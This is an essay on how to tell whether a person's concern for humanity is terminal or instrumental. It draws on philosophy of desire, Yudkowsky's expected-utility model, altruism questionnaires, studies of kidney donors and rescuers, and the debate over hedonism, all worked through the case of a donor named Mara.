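# Whether altruism toward humanity is a terminal or an instrumental value, and how to tell

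## The question and the distinctions it needs

Altruism toward humanity is concern for the welfare of human beings in general, most of whom the altruist will never meet. This concern is a terminal value for someone who wants humanity to do well for its own sake, and an instrumental value for someone who wants it only because they believe it leads to something else they want, such as safety, company or a good opinion of themselves. Philosophers have argued since Plato's *Republic* about whether anyone helps others except to serve themselves. Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". Butler, Hume, Rousseau and Adam Smith thought that people sometimes help others without aiming to benefit themselves.

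Terminal and instrumental concern for humanity can lead to the same donations and votes, so for most of a person's life it matters little which kind she has. It begins to matter when she is about to change a great deal. Suppose Mara gives a tenth of her salary to pay for vaccinations abroad and says she cares what becomes of humanity. Surgeons are about to remove part of her brain. Or, in more hypothetical cases, engineers are about to raise her intelligence far above anyone else's, or to make an upload of her, a copy of her brain running on a computer. She says she will go on caring. A friend asks how she knows, since perhaps she cares about people because she needs them, and afterwards she will not. Mara's sincerity does not answer the friend, because a person can sincerely want something and be mistaken about why she wants it.

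### How one desire gives rise to another

On the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Beliefs also combine with desires to cause new desires. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, by Doris, Stich, Walmsley and Schulz in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of a person who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the espresso bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief cause her to want to go there. That desire can combine with a further belief, such as one about the quickest route, to cause another desire, and so on until she desires to do something so simple that she can just do it. Every desire after the first is instrumental, meaning that she has it because she thinks satisfying it will lead to something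 else she desires.

A terminal desire, also called an "ultimate" desire, is one that this kind of practical reasoning neither produces nor sustains. Reasoning may have produced a desire long ago that now persists without it. For a person facing a great change, what matters is what sustains the desire now.

Not every desire can be instrumental. Suppose Mara wants the vaccinations because she wants fewer children to die, wants that because she wants a prosperous world, and wants a prosperous world because she wants a comfortable old age. If she had each desire only because of another, the chain would either go on forever or loop back on itself, and neither would explain why she wants any of these things. So at least one of her desires must be terminal. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show which desire that is. A terminal desire for either a comfortable old age or for children to live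 would end the chain.

A person can value the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) describes a cyclist who values a bicycle for winning races and also appreciates its sleek design for its own sake. Mara may likewise want humanity to prosper for its own sake and because her pension depends on it. Her concern would then be both terminal and instrumental, and the useful question is how much of it would remain without the pension.

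### Means, instances and causes

People who suspect that Mara's concern is "really about" something else may have any of three quite different relations in mind.

A person may value humanity's welfare as a *means*. Mara wants a comfortable old age, believes it depends on staffed hospitals and a working economy, and therefore wants humanity to do well. If she had an annuity that would pay out whatever happened to everybody else, and she believed that it would, she would lose this reason to care about humanity's welfare.

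Humanity's welfare may instead be an *instance of a wider value*. Mara wants all sentient beings to fare well and believes that humans are sentient, so she wants humans to fare well. As in the espresso example, this desire comes from another desire and a belief. But human welfare is part of the welfare of sentient beings rather than a cause of it, so when humans fare well, part of what she wants has already happened. An annuity would not weaken this concern. She would lose it if she came to believe that humans feel nothing, and she might move her money elsewhere if she came to believe that other creatures suffer more.

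Lastly, something may only *cause* Mara to have the value. When she was four, her parents praised her for sharing her toys, and thirty years later she cares what happens to strangers. The praise helps explain why she has this desire, but it isn't what the desire is for. If she discovered that her parents had only wanted a quiet afternoon, she could still care about strangers just as much.

The terms "terminal" and "instrumental" have no obvious place for a concern that is an instance of a wider value. Tenen points out that valuing something "for the sake of something else" covers more than valuing it as a means. For example, a cook values a cup of sugar as part of a cake, and a miner values a canary as a sign of safe air. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) gives the example of Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage and not, or not only, for anything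 the ring does. A blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), draws a related distinction between things that are themselves of ultimate concern and things that contribute value to something larger. If Mara's concern for humanity is an instance of a wider value, it would be wrong to call humanity a mere tool of hers or to assume that humanity in particular is what she ultimately cares about.

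Some critics object to separating a desire's cause from its aim. Doris and colleagues report that Piccinini and Schulz (2019) would sort desires partly by their origin. If rewards have trained a person to want others' welfare for its own sake, she has that desire because she once benefited from it. Piccinini and Schulz therefore see some egoism in the desire, but they still count it as altruism, of a kind they call "non-classical". Their scheme may well be the right one for a history of Mara's character, but what she now wants and what now supports that desire matter more for predicting what she will do next.

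### What a person values and what is valuable

People can also confuse Mara's attitude with the worth of its object. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separated two contrasts that philosophers often treat as one. The first is between ends, which people value for their own sake, and means, which they value for the sake of something else. The second is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source. As Langton reads her, the first contrast concerns how people value things, and the second concerns how things have value. Langton amends the scheme because penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anybody valued it, but she keeps the distinction between valuing and having value.

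Her examples show how far the two can differ. A miser values money for its own sake, though money is good only for what it buys. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, though the bear has no value at all. Calling Mara's concern "terminal" likewise describes how she values humanity. Showing that her concern is terminal would not show that humanity deserves to be valued that way, or vice versa.

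The slip is easy to make because justifications and desires can both be traced back through similar chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes an imagined conversation in which someone asks why it is good to help people in need. The first answer is that satisfying their needs is good, and the next is that this is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. Sooner or later the answer has to be that something "just is" good. This is a chain of justifications, not desires. When Mara says that it just is good for people to flourish, she has told her friend where her justifications stop, but her willingness to pay for vaccinations could still depend on a desire for esteem.

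Korsgaard points out that merging the two contrasts makes anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant look like a mere means to pleasure. This problem bears directly on altruism. Mara enjoys hearing that an outbreak has ended, and perhaps she would never have come to care about such news if she hadn't enjoyed it. Neither would make the end of the outbreak a mere means to her enjoyment.

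### Egoism, altruism and principlism

*Psychological egoism* is the view that all of a person's terminal desires are for their own good. Hedonism, its best-known version, holds that the only terminal desires are to gain pleasure and avoid pain. *Psychological altruism* is the view that people sometimes have a terminal desire for another's welfare. Both are claims about how human motivation works, and *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguishes them from ethical egoism and ethical altruism, which concern how people should behave. Egoism is the stronger claim because it covers every terminal desire that anyone has, so a single terminal desire for someone else's welfare would refute it.

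Refuting egoism would not establish altruism, because some desires aim at neither one's own good nor anyone else's. Bishop Butler noticed in 1726 that a vengeful person wants another to be harmed, which is neither self-interested nor a desire for the other's welfare. Doris and colleagues add the desires for great works of art to be preserved, for space exploration to continue, and to do one's duty or obey God. If some of people's terminal desires are of these kinds and the rest are selfish, egoism and altruism are both false.

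The psychologist Daniel Batson uses the term *principlism* for motivation whose terminal aim is to uphold a moral principle, such as fairness or the greatest good of the greatest number. Concern for humanity is especially open to this interpretation because few people can picture eight billion strangers, while many can hold a principle that covers them. If Mara gives because a utilitarian principle requires it, she is not an egoist, but humanity's welfare is not her terminal value either, since she would stop giving if she became convinced that the principle required something else. Her terminal aim could also be to follow a cultural norm, such as the old norm of giving away a tenth of one's income. Sripada and Stich (2006) propose that people have terminal desires to comply with the norms of their culture.

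Biologists call an organism's behaviour altruistic if it lowers the organism's own fitness (roughly, the number of its descendants) and raises the fitness of others. Doris and colleagues, following Sober and Wilson (1998), hold that altruism in this sense implies nothing about motives. An organism with no mind can be a biological altruist, while a parent with a terminal desire for her children's welfare is a psychological altruist even though helping them typically increases her own fitness. So the popular argument that natural selection must have eliminated real kindness fails, and self-sacrifice among insects is not evidence of kindness in people. Some economists and anthropologists call an act altruistic if it results from a preference for improving others' welfare at some personal sacrifice. That preference may be instrumental, so altruism in their sense is compatible with egoism.

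### The basic test

If a belief holds an instrumental desire in place, then removing the belief should remove the desire. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, makes the point with a deliberately simple model of a decision-maker. The model has a list of actions A, a list of outcomes O, a utility U(O) for each outcome, and a probability P(O | A) of each outcome given each action. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility:

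EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes.

In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia, and the man assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. The man believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Those are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug, so he wants to give it. If he comes to believe that penicillin would cut her chance to 0.1, the expected utility of giving it falls to 0.1 while that of withholding it stays at 0.3, and he will fight to keep the drug away from her. His utilities haven't changed. Terminal values are part of the utility function U, while instrumental values depend on P, his factual beliefs.

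To apply the test, Mara first picks an end that humanity's welfare might serve, such as her own comfort. She then drops the belief that humanity's welfare serves that end, in imagination or in fact, keeps everything else the same, and checks how much she still cares about humanity's welfare. If she no longer cares, her concern was a means to comfort. If she still cares to some degree, comfort was not the only reason for her concern. The remaining concern might still serve esteem or company, so she has to test each of those separately.

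A desire that fades when a belief changes is not always instrumental. Tenen notes that several philosophers think people value family heirlooms for their own sake, but only on condition that the object has the right history (other philosophers deny this). A woman who learns that her grandmother never owned a ring may stop cherishing it, even though she never valued it as a means to something else. She lost a belief about what the ring is. Mara's friend must therefore remove only the belief that humanity serves some end, and leave in place other beliefs, such as the belief that human beings have feelings.

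A value also doesn't become instrumental because a larger one outweighs it. In Yudkowsky's example, rescuing a man's sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would let her die, and weep, but he would still have valued her life for its own sake.

Yudkowsky uses the model to argue against an egoist who claims that a mother helps her son only for the happy belief that he is well. If that were so, she would be indifferent between a future in which he thrives and one in which she falsely believes he does, and she would be unlikely to die pushing him out of the path of a truck. The egoist may answer that she must have valued that choice above the others, but this means only that the act had the highest expected utility for her. In the model that is true of every choice, selfish or not, so it doesn't tell us what outcome she was trying to reach. Yudkowsky's argument works against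 an egoist who makes selfishness true by definition, but not against one who claims that the mother preferred death to the years of grief she foresaw. That is a factual claim, and settling it takes evidence.

Signs that are easier to check than the test are unreliable. One is strength of feeling. Tenen observes that a man can slam the bonnet of his broken-down car in real anger, though he values the car only for transport. Another is irreplaceability. A woman who has lost the heirloom ring of her partner's grandmother may accept no substitute, though she values the ring only for her partner's sake. And one pleasure may replace another exactly like it, even though each is good for its own sake. So Mara's strong feelings about humanity, and her refusal to accept anything in exchange for it, are only weak evidence that her concern is terminal.

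She and her friend have to judge whether her concern for humanity is terminal and whether it would last through the change. Neither answer implies the other. Surgery might destroy whatever in her brain a terminal value depends on without changing any of her beliefs about what humanity is good for. An instrumental concern could last indefinitely in someone who continued to need other people and knew it.

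## Saying exactly what the concern is for

Before Mara can test whether she values humanity only as a means, she has to say exactly what her concern is for. She might want each human being to fare well, or the species to go on existing. She might be loyal to humanity as a group she belongs to, or care about humans as one kind of creature that can suffer and enjoy life. Or she might want to live by a principle such as impartial benevolence, the idea that people should help wherever help does the most good.

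A person can want any of these for its own sake, so a friend who misjudges what they want can easily misjudge why they want it. Suppose an upload of Mara stops caring about humans soon after the engineers start it. Her friend might conclude that Mara had only cared about people because she needed them. But perhaps she was loyal to humanity for its own sake, as a group she belonged to, and the upload no longer counts itself as a member. Or suppose Mara says she would be content if happier creatures took humanity's place. Her friend may take this as indifference to people, but someone who cares about every creature that can feel might say the same.

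### Five objects and four questions

Mara can tell the five objects apart by imagining four separate changes: she stops being human, happier beings replace humans, the people in need are far away and very numerous, or nobody else shares her principle. The answers below assume that her concern is terminal and that nothing else about her changes.

| What Mara cares about | She stops being human | Happier beings replace humans | The needy are distant and numerous | No one shares her principle |
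|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each human's welfare | Persists | Persists for any humans left, but does not pass to the new beings | Persists, and more people in need means more reason to help | Persists |
| The survival of the species | Persists | Persists, as opposition to the replacement | Gives a reason to help only if the species is in danger | Persists |
| A group she belongs to | Lapses, unless she still counts herself as a member | Does not pass to the new beings, unless she counts them as members | Persists if she sees strangers as fellow members | Persists while she feels she belongs |
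| Humans as one kind of sentient being | Persists | Passes to the new beings | Persists, and more people in need means more reason to help | Persists |
| A principle of impartial benevolence | Persists if the principle still applies to her | Depends on whom the principle covers | Persists | Persists if she thinks the principle correct, but may lapse if she was following a shared norm |

Becoming something other than human matters most to a person whose concern is loyalty to a group, and even then the effect depends on how she defines the group. An upload is excluded if membership requires a human body, but she still belongs if a human past is enough, as an emigrant may still feel Irish. Some principles also depend on being human. If Mara were no longer human, "humans should look after one another" would stop applying to her, but "anyone who can relieve suffering should do so" would still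 apply.

Her answer about replacement depends on how it happens. Imagine that everyone now alive has a long and contented life, nobody has children, and happier beings inherit the Earth. If Mara cares about each human's welfare, she has little to object to, unless she also counts the humans who will never be born. If she cares about the survival of the species, she has lost what she cared about. If she cares about sentient beings, things have gone well. She would learn less about what she values by imagining a violent replacement, because nearly every concern in the table would give her some reason to oppose it.

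Mara can test whether she cares about people's welfare or the species' survival by considering harm to many people far away. A disease that kills a million people a year in distant countries gives her a million reasons to act if she cares about each person, but almost none if she cares only that the species lasts. She may also find that none of the five objects fits, because she cares only about the people whose troubles happen to move her.

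Others' agreement with her principle matters mainly if her terminal aim is to follow a shared norm, because a norm is no longer shared once nobody else follows it. If she thinks impartial benevolence is correct, she can follow it even if nobody else does.

Most people's answers will fall in more than one row. Mara may wish individual people well, feel that she is one of them, and also dread extinction. She then has to test each concern separately, since one could be terminal and another instrumental.

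### What questionnaires can tell her

Psychologists' questionnaires for measuring concern for humanity often mix these objects together. McFarland, Webb and Brown published the best-known one, the Identification With All Humanity scale, in 2012. *In search of the super-humane (those who identify with all of humanity)* (Jarrett, 2012) describes its nine three-part items. In one, Americans rate how much they identify with people in their community, Americans, and all humans everywhere. The item explains "identify with" as feeling a part of a group, feeling love toward it and having concern for it. In the original ten studies, high scorers valued American and Afghan lives more equally than other people, knew more about humanitarian problems, and were more willing to give to international charities.

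However, feeling part of a group is different from wanting to help it, and a person can do either without the other. In *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity of the Identification with All Humanity Scale*, Reysen and Hackett (2016) found in three samples that the scale's items fall into two clusters. One covers helping, responsibility and loyalty, and the other covers group membership. Later papers, including *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?*, call these "concern" and "bond". If Mara fills in the scale, she should keep the two scores separate, because becoming an upload might end her bond with humanity without changing her concern for it.

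Feeling close to humanity also differs from holding a principle about it. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane and colleagues compared the humanity scale with the two parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. *Impartial beneficence* is agreement that people should promote everyone's welfare impartially, even if this requires personal sacrifice. *Instrumental harm* is acceptance of harming some people for the greater good. Identification with humanity correlated at 0.33 with impartial beneficence and at −0.19 with instrumental harm. The first correlation means that either score accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the other, so how close a person feels to humanity is a poor guide to whether she holds the principle.

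The Moral Expansiveness Scale covers animals, plants and places as well as people. Respondents place each of 30 entities in one of four zones (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018, *Moral expansiveness short form*). The inner circle is for entities that deserve the highest concern and a sense of personal responsibility, and each entity placed there scores 3. Entities score 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes of moral concern, and 0 outside the moral boundary. The researchers combine the scores into a single total.

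Two people can get the same total while caring about quite different things. Someone who puts all 18 human entries in the inner circle and everything else outside the boundary scores 54, as does someone who puts 24 entries of all kinds in the outer circle and the other six on the fringes. Scores for individual entries are more useful. Among the American adults whom Crimston and colleagues surveyed online, family and friends averaged 2.90, outgroups such as foreign citizens 1.54, and villains such as murderers 0.46. Villains would have scored much higher if these people had cared about humans simply as humans. If they had cared about whatever can feel, chimpanzees, dolphins and cows would have scored well above coral reefs and old forests, but the animals averaged 1.30 and the places 1.36. Most people, then, seem to base moral standing heavily on closeness and good conduct.

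Respondents can put everything in the inner circle without giving anything up. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* instead had participants divide 100 "moral units" among 16 circles, ranging from immediate family to all things in existence. This is closer to how a person spends money, but it assumes that the total amount of concern is fixed, so that caring more about mammals means caring less about someone else. A person whose concern for animals takes nothing from her concern for people cannot show this in her answers.

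None of these scales separates terminal from instrumental concern. Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) describes a survey in which Spencer Greenberg tried to separate them. Respondents sorted 60 possible values into those they didn't hold, those they held but not terminally, and those they held terminally, which the survey calls "intrinsic". Greenberg excluded people who seemed not to have understood the distinction, about 30 per cent of the data, and analysed the remaining 215 respondents.

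One item, "That humanity is not replaced by another, more intelligent life form", was among the seven values that most distinguished conservatives from liberals of the same age and gender. Less suffering for strangers and less suffering for animals were among the values that most distinguished effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. "That I continue to care about other people" was more typical of those outside the movement, and it concerns the respondent's own character. These results show differences between groups, not how common each value is. Clearer Thinking also warns that people find it very hard to judge their own intrinsic values. The items are still useful to Mara, because she can mark strangers' suffering as a terminal concern and humanity's replacement as no concern at all, or the reverse.

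### People who give up a great deal for strangers

Ticking a box takes little effort, so psychologists have also studied people who made large sacrifices for others. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 347 such people with 207 controls. The altruists were 27 rescuers who had won medals for risking their lives, 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 68 who had given one to a particular person, 12 liver donors, 55 bone marrow or stem cell donors, and 53 humanitarian aid workers. All of them completed tests of personality, empathy, psychopathy and attitudes to risk.

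A subset of 217 altruists and 58 controls also did a task that measures *social discounting*, the rate at which people's generosity falls as the recipient becomes more distant. Each participant imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, and then made a series of choices between keeping a sum of money and giving it up for the person at position 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The researchers fitted the choices to the formula

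v = V₀ / (1 + kN),

where N is the person's position on the list, v is the amount the participant would give up for them, V₀ is the amount before any discount for distance, and k is the discount rate. To take round numbers, suppose V₀ is $90 and k is 0.05. The participant would give up about $86 for the closest person and $15 for the hundredth. If k were a quarter as large, she would give up about $89 for the closest person and $40 for the hundredth. So people with quite different values of k can treat their families almost alike and strangers very differently.

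People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a log k 1.33 lower than the controls, so their k was about a quarter as large if the logarithms are natural. Liver donors, aid workers and people who had given a kidney to a particular person also discounted less than the controls. The differences for heroic rescuers and marrow donors were too small to be reliable. Altruists in five of the six groups also scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait whose opposite is seeking gain at other people's expense. Self-reported empathy didn't distinguish altruists from controls.

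These results count against the idea that everyone's concern fades steeply with distance, but we can learn little from them about what the concern is for. We would expect low discounting from someone who cares about each human, about all sentient beings, or about an impartial principle. The list also stops well short of humanity, since the hundredth person is someone the participant might recognise but could not name. And the researchers tested the altruists after their sacrifices, and making those sacrifices may have changed how the altruists saw themselves. Rhoads and colleagues think this unlikely, because the altruists did not rate themselves as especially compassionate and tended to say in interviews that anyone would have done the same.

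*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to identifying what altruists' concern is for. The researchers gave the Moral Expansiveness Scale and other measures to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 controls. Both altruistic groups had more concern than the controls for highly sentient animals and for every category of human outside friends and family, including stigmatised people and villains. The effective altruists also had more concern for less sentient animals. Neither group differed from the controls on plants or natural environments. So the altruists' extra concern seems to go to creatures that can feel, which fits the view that they value humans as one kind of sentient being.

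The organ donors cared about friends and family as much as the controls did, while the effective altruists cared less. The donors scored higher than both other groups on one measure of group loyalty but lower than the controls on another. Law and colleagues suggest that some donors may count a very wide range of people as their group, or that donors may hold all their moral commitments more strongly. If a donor cares about strangers as fellow members of her group, her concern is for something different from an effective altruist's, even when they help the same people.

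Both groups endorsed impartial beneficence more than the controls did, and the effective altruists endorsed it most. Yet among the effective altruists, endorsing it didn't predict which charities they chose in a task with a real donation at stake. Those with broader moral concern more often chose the charity that did more good. This suggests that the principle wasn't what moved them, but the evidence is slight because the donation was only one dollar and cost them nothing.

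The earlier *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 58 controls. The donors also scored higher on impartial beneficence, but they didn't differ from controls on the general values of universalism and benevolence. They were more concerned about harm, a difference that Law and colleagues did not find. The samples in these donor studies may overlap, because Abigail Marsh co-authored all of them and few people give a kidney to a stranger.

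A donor's concern for humanity might depend on a flattering view of people, so that disappointment could end it. *Beliefs about humanity, not higher power, predict extraordinary altruism* (Amormino, O'Connell and colleagues, 2022) compared the beliefs of 56 kidney donors and 75 controls. The donors were less likely than the controls to believe that some people are purely evil, but no more likely to believe that some are purely good, and no more religious or spiritual. *New psychology research provides unique insight into the nature of extraordinary altruism* (Dolan, 2022) quotes Amormino's warning that the study is correlational, so it can't establish that milder views of human nature lead people to donate. But the result fits the donors' higher concern for villains, and both findings suggest that donors don't require people to deserve help.

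### Rescuers and the human family

People who sheltered Jews during the Second World War have described whom they thought they were helping. *The Heart of Altruism* (Monroe, 1995) examines the experiences of altruists such as Otto, a German businessman who rescued more than a hundred people. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity in adulthood* (Hamer and McFarland, 2023) quotes Monroe's conclusion that altruists see themselves as "part of all mankind rather than as members of any particular group". The idea of belonging to one human family came up repeatedly in her interviews.

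It isn't obvious what the phrase "one human family" says the concern is for. Taken literally, a family is a group that the rescuer belongs to, and a rescuer who left it might stop caring. But the phrase may also mean that group membership shouldn't matter. When the authorities told the French pastor André Trocmé to hand over the names of all the Jews, he answered, as Jarrett reports, "We only know people." He described those in danger as people and didn't mention belonging with them. Monroe, in the Los Angeles Times (1997), spoke both of seeing humanity in another person and of sharing it. Because every rescuer was human, the interviews can't show whether rescuers cared about others for being human or for belonging to the same group as them.

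Monroe also thinks that much altruism is spontaneous. She gave the example of once jumping into water to help someone, without any thought she could remember. If rescuers acted the same way, their later statements about a common humanity may be interpretations of what they did. Those statements are still evidence about what they value, but weaker evidence about what moved them when someone knocked at the door.

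### One person at a time

Someone who says she cares about humanity may in practice care about one person after another. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) holds that empathic concern produces a terminal desire to benefit the particular person for whom it is felt. This concern is much narrower than concern for humanity, and its object need not even be human. Batson notes in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that people can extend the same nurturing feeling to their pets. When Mara pictures a child in a clinic and gives, she may care about that child, and "humanity" may be only her name for a long series of such children.

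*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) reported two experiments that supported the prediction that people who feel empathy for one person will sometimes favour that person unjustly. In the second, participants could move someone called Sheri Summers into a group that would receive immediate help. If Mara did this, her later reaction would help show whom she cares about. She would regret it once she thought about the people who had to wait if she cared equally about each human's welfare, but not if she cared only about Sheri.

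Psychologists have long cited the *identifiable-victim effect* as evidence that most people's concern is of this narrow kind. It is the tendency to give more to a particular victim than to one known only as a statistic. In *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that participants gave more to compensate someone who had lost money when the recipient had already been picked than when the recipient was about to be picked, even though they learned nothing personal about the recipient. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people who were taught about this discrepancy gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell.

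More recent tests cast serious doubt on the effect. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2007 work and found an effect size of 0.000, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered replication of a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov, with 2,003 participants. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, they found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. In a signed peer review, Feldman cites a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects that found an average correlation of only 0.05. When Maier and colleagues corrected it for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, it fell to 0.002.

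Gilad Feldman co-authored both replications, so it would be good for other groups to confirm the result. Even so, given the sample sizes and the correction for publication bias, it would be unwise to base an argument on the effect. The failure to replicate it doesn't establish that people care about humanity at large, since someone who gives equally little to a named child and an unnamed one may care about neither.

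Insensitivity to numbers is different from favoring identified victims. A person could treat named and unnamed victims alike and still feel no more about ten thousand deaths than about ten. Majumder and colleagues distinguish research on how donors respond to knowing who the victim is from research on how they respond as the number of victims changes.

Mara can check herself for this by imagining two programmes that cost the same. One protects ten children and has sent her a photograph of one of them, while the other protects a thousand and has sent nothing. If she cares about each child, or holds an impartial principle, she has far more reason to choose the second. If she chooses the first and on reflection sees nothing wrong with that, her concern is probably for the child in the photograph. If she chooses the first and wishes she hadn't, she probably does care about the other children,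 but the photograph moved her more than the number did. The size of her donations is a poor test, because she gives a tenth of her salary, which is what she has decided she can afford, whether a thousand children need vaccinating or a million.

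## Questioning oneself with reasons and imagined cases

Suppose Mara has decided that she wants each person to fare well. The easiest way for her to check whether she wants this for the sake of something else is to question herself. She can ask herself why she wants each thing until she runs out of reasons. She can also run the basic test in her imagination, taking away one benefit at a time.

### Asking "what for?"

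Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to be healthy, because sickness is painful. He can give no reason for hating pain, so Hume concludes that avoiding pain is an ultimate end for him. The man might also say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. One desire can therefore serve several others, and Mara has to follow each line of reasons to its end.

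A woman pays for vaccinations so that children won't catch measles, and she wants that so that they will grow up. When a friend asks why she wants them to grow up, she says it's for their sake and gives no further reason. A week later she gives a different answer, that desperate countries start wars and she would like to live in peace. She may want the children to grow up for both reasons.

The friend asks "what for?" rather than "why?" because "why?" invites a justification ("it's right") or personal history ("my parents brought me up that way").

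If Mara has no answer, her silence is hard to interpret. She may have reached a terminal value. Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, observes that a person who values autonomy for its own sake will find it as hard to say why as to say why he cares about his own pleasure. But Mara could also have no answer because her concern has a purpose she has never noticed. Her friend can help by suggesting purposes for her to test.

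### Taking the benefits away

Greenberg's version of the test is to "screen off" all of a thing's effects. Most people value money, but if hyperinflation left them unable to buy anything with it, they would see it as worthless paper. They would still value a wonderful experience that led to nothing else.

Mara gives £300 a month. She imagines losing four benefits one by one, without regaining any, and writes down what she thinks she would still give. She assumes throughout that the vaccines work as well as ever.

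| Benefit removed | What Mara imagines | What she would still give |
|---|---|---|
| None | Her life as it is | £300 |
| Gratitude | The families never learn that anyone paid | £300 |
| Reputation | Nobody she knows ever finds out that she gives | £260 |
| A good conscience | She forgets each gift at once, and would feel no guilt if she stopped | £220 |
| A safer world | The diseases and their consequences can never reach her country | £200 |

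She keeps the earlier losses in place because either of two benefits, such as gratitude and reputation, might be enough on its own to keep her giving. If she took away only one at a time, her giving wouldn't change, and she would wrongly conclude that neither matters. For the same reason, the size of each drop may depend on the order she chose, so she shouldn't read much into it. The last figure matters more because, if her answers are right, £200 of her giving doesn't depend on any of the four benefits.

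Her £200 donation could still serve a fifth goal, such as upholding a moral principle. To check, she imagines becoming convinced that no principle requires her to give anything, while the children still need vaccines. If she would then keep the money, her motive was to uphold a principle, which is called principlism.

Conscience is the hardest benefit to imagine away. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, describes an act done only for "the glow of moral self-approbation", but people also give to avoid guilt, so Mara has to imagine feeling neither. Her real conscience still affects her while she does this. When she pictures herself giving nothing and feeling no guilt, she may feel guilty about that imagined choice, and write down £220 because of the guilt she was supposed to set aside.

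Greenberg warns of a similar mistake. A man who wonders whether he values a heap of gold coins for its own sake remembers to assume that he can't spend them, but still assumes he could melt them into a statue of himself. Mara might likewise imagine giving in secret but still picture her family finding the receipts after her death. If a detail of the scene especially pleases her, she should change it and ask herself again.

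Greenberg also distinguishes valuing something from feeling good at the thought of it. People love watching kittens play with yarn, but few want to fill the universe with them. He advises against making a large decision on one day's reflection, because answers vary with mood and even with what a person ate for breakfast. After reading philosophy, he believed that, apart from what he wanted for himself and those close to him, he valued only the happiness of conscious beings and their freedom from suffering. Over several years, he came to think that he had described his values wrongly, and that he also cared about such things as people believing what is true.

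### Whether pleasure in another's good presupposes concern

A hedonist will say that Mara gives because it makes her feel good. Butler replied in 1726 that such pleasure itself needs explaining. He observed that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. By the same reasoning, if Mara is pleased to hear that strangers have recovered, she must already have wanted them to recover.

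Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, applies this argument to a story about Abraham Lincoln, which may be apocryphal. Lincoln was on a coach, telling a fellow passenger that people do good only out of selfishness, when they passed a sow whose piglets were in danger of drowning. He stopped the coach and lifted the piglets out of the mud. He explained that this was "the very essence of selfishness", since he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg answers that rescuing the pigs could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about them. He also borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage.

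The ocean liner example is a good answer to anyone who infers from Mara's enjoyment that she is after enjoyment. But Butler and Feinberg also want to establish that she wants other people's good for its own sake. Sober and Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), show that this further conclusion doesn't follow. A desire for food may well have to come before the pleasure of eating. A hedonist can accept this and add that the diner wanted food because he already wanted pleasure and believed that food would provide it. Mara may likewise want strangers to recover because she has learned that such news cheers her up.

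Feinberg could ask why the news would cheer her up if she didn't care about the strangers. His own distinction between two meanings of "pleasure" suggests an answer. Pleasure can mean satisfaction at getting what one wanted, which requires an earlier desire. It can also mean an agreeable sensation, such as the warmth of a bath, which a person can enjoy without having wanted it beforehand. Unpleasant sensations, such as the sound of a fork scraping a plate, don't require an earlier desire either. If the sow's squealing affected Lincoln like that, he would have felt better once it stopped, whether or not he cared about pigs. His discomfort would have been personal distress, which he might also have relieved by riding out of earshot.

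Feinberg also argues that hedonism leads to an infinite regress. If people desire only satisfaction, it can only be the satisfaction of their desire for satisfaction, and so on without end. This works against someone who thinks that people want nothing but satisfaction, even instrumentally. A more careful hedonist can say exactly which desires get satisfied, because she thinks that people have one terminal desire, for pleasant feelings, and many instrumental ones, for things like food, company and good news.

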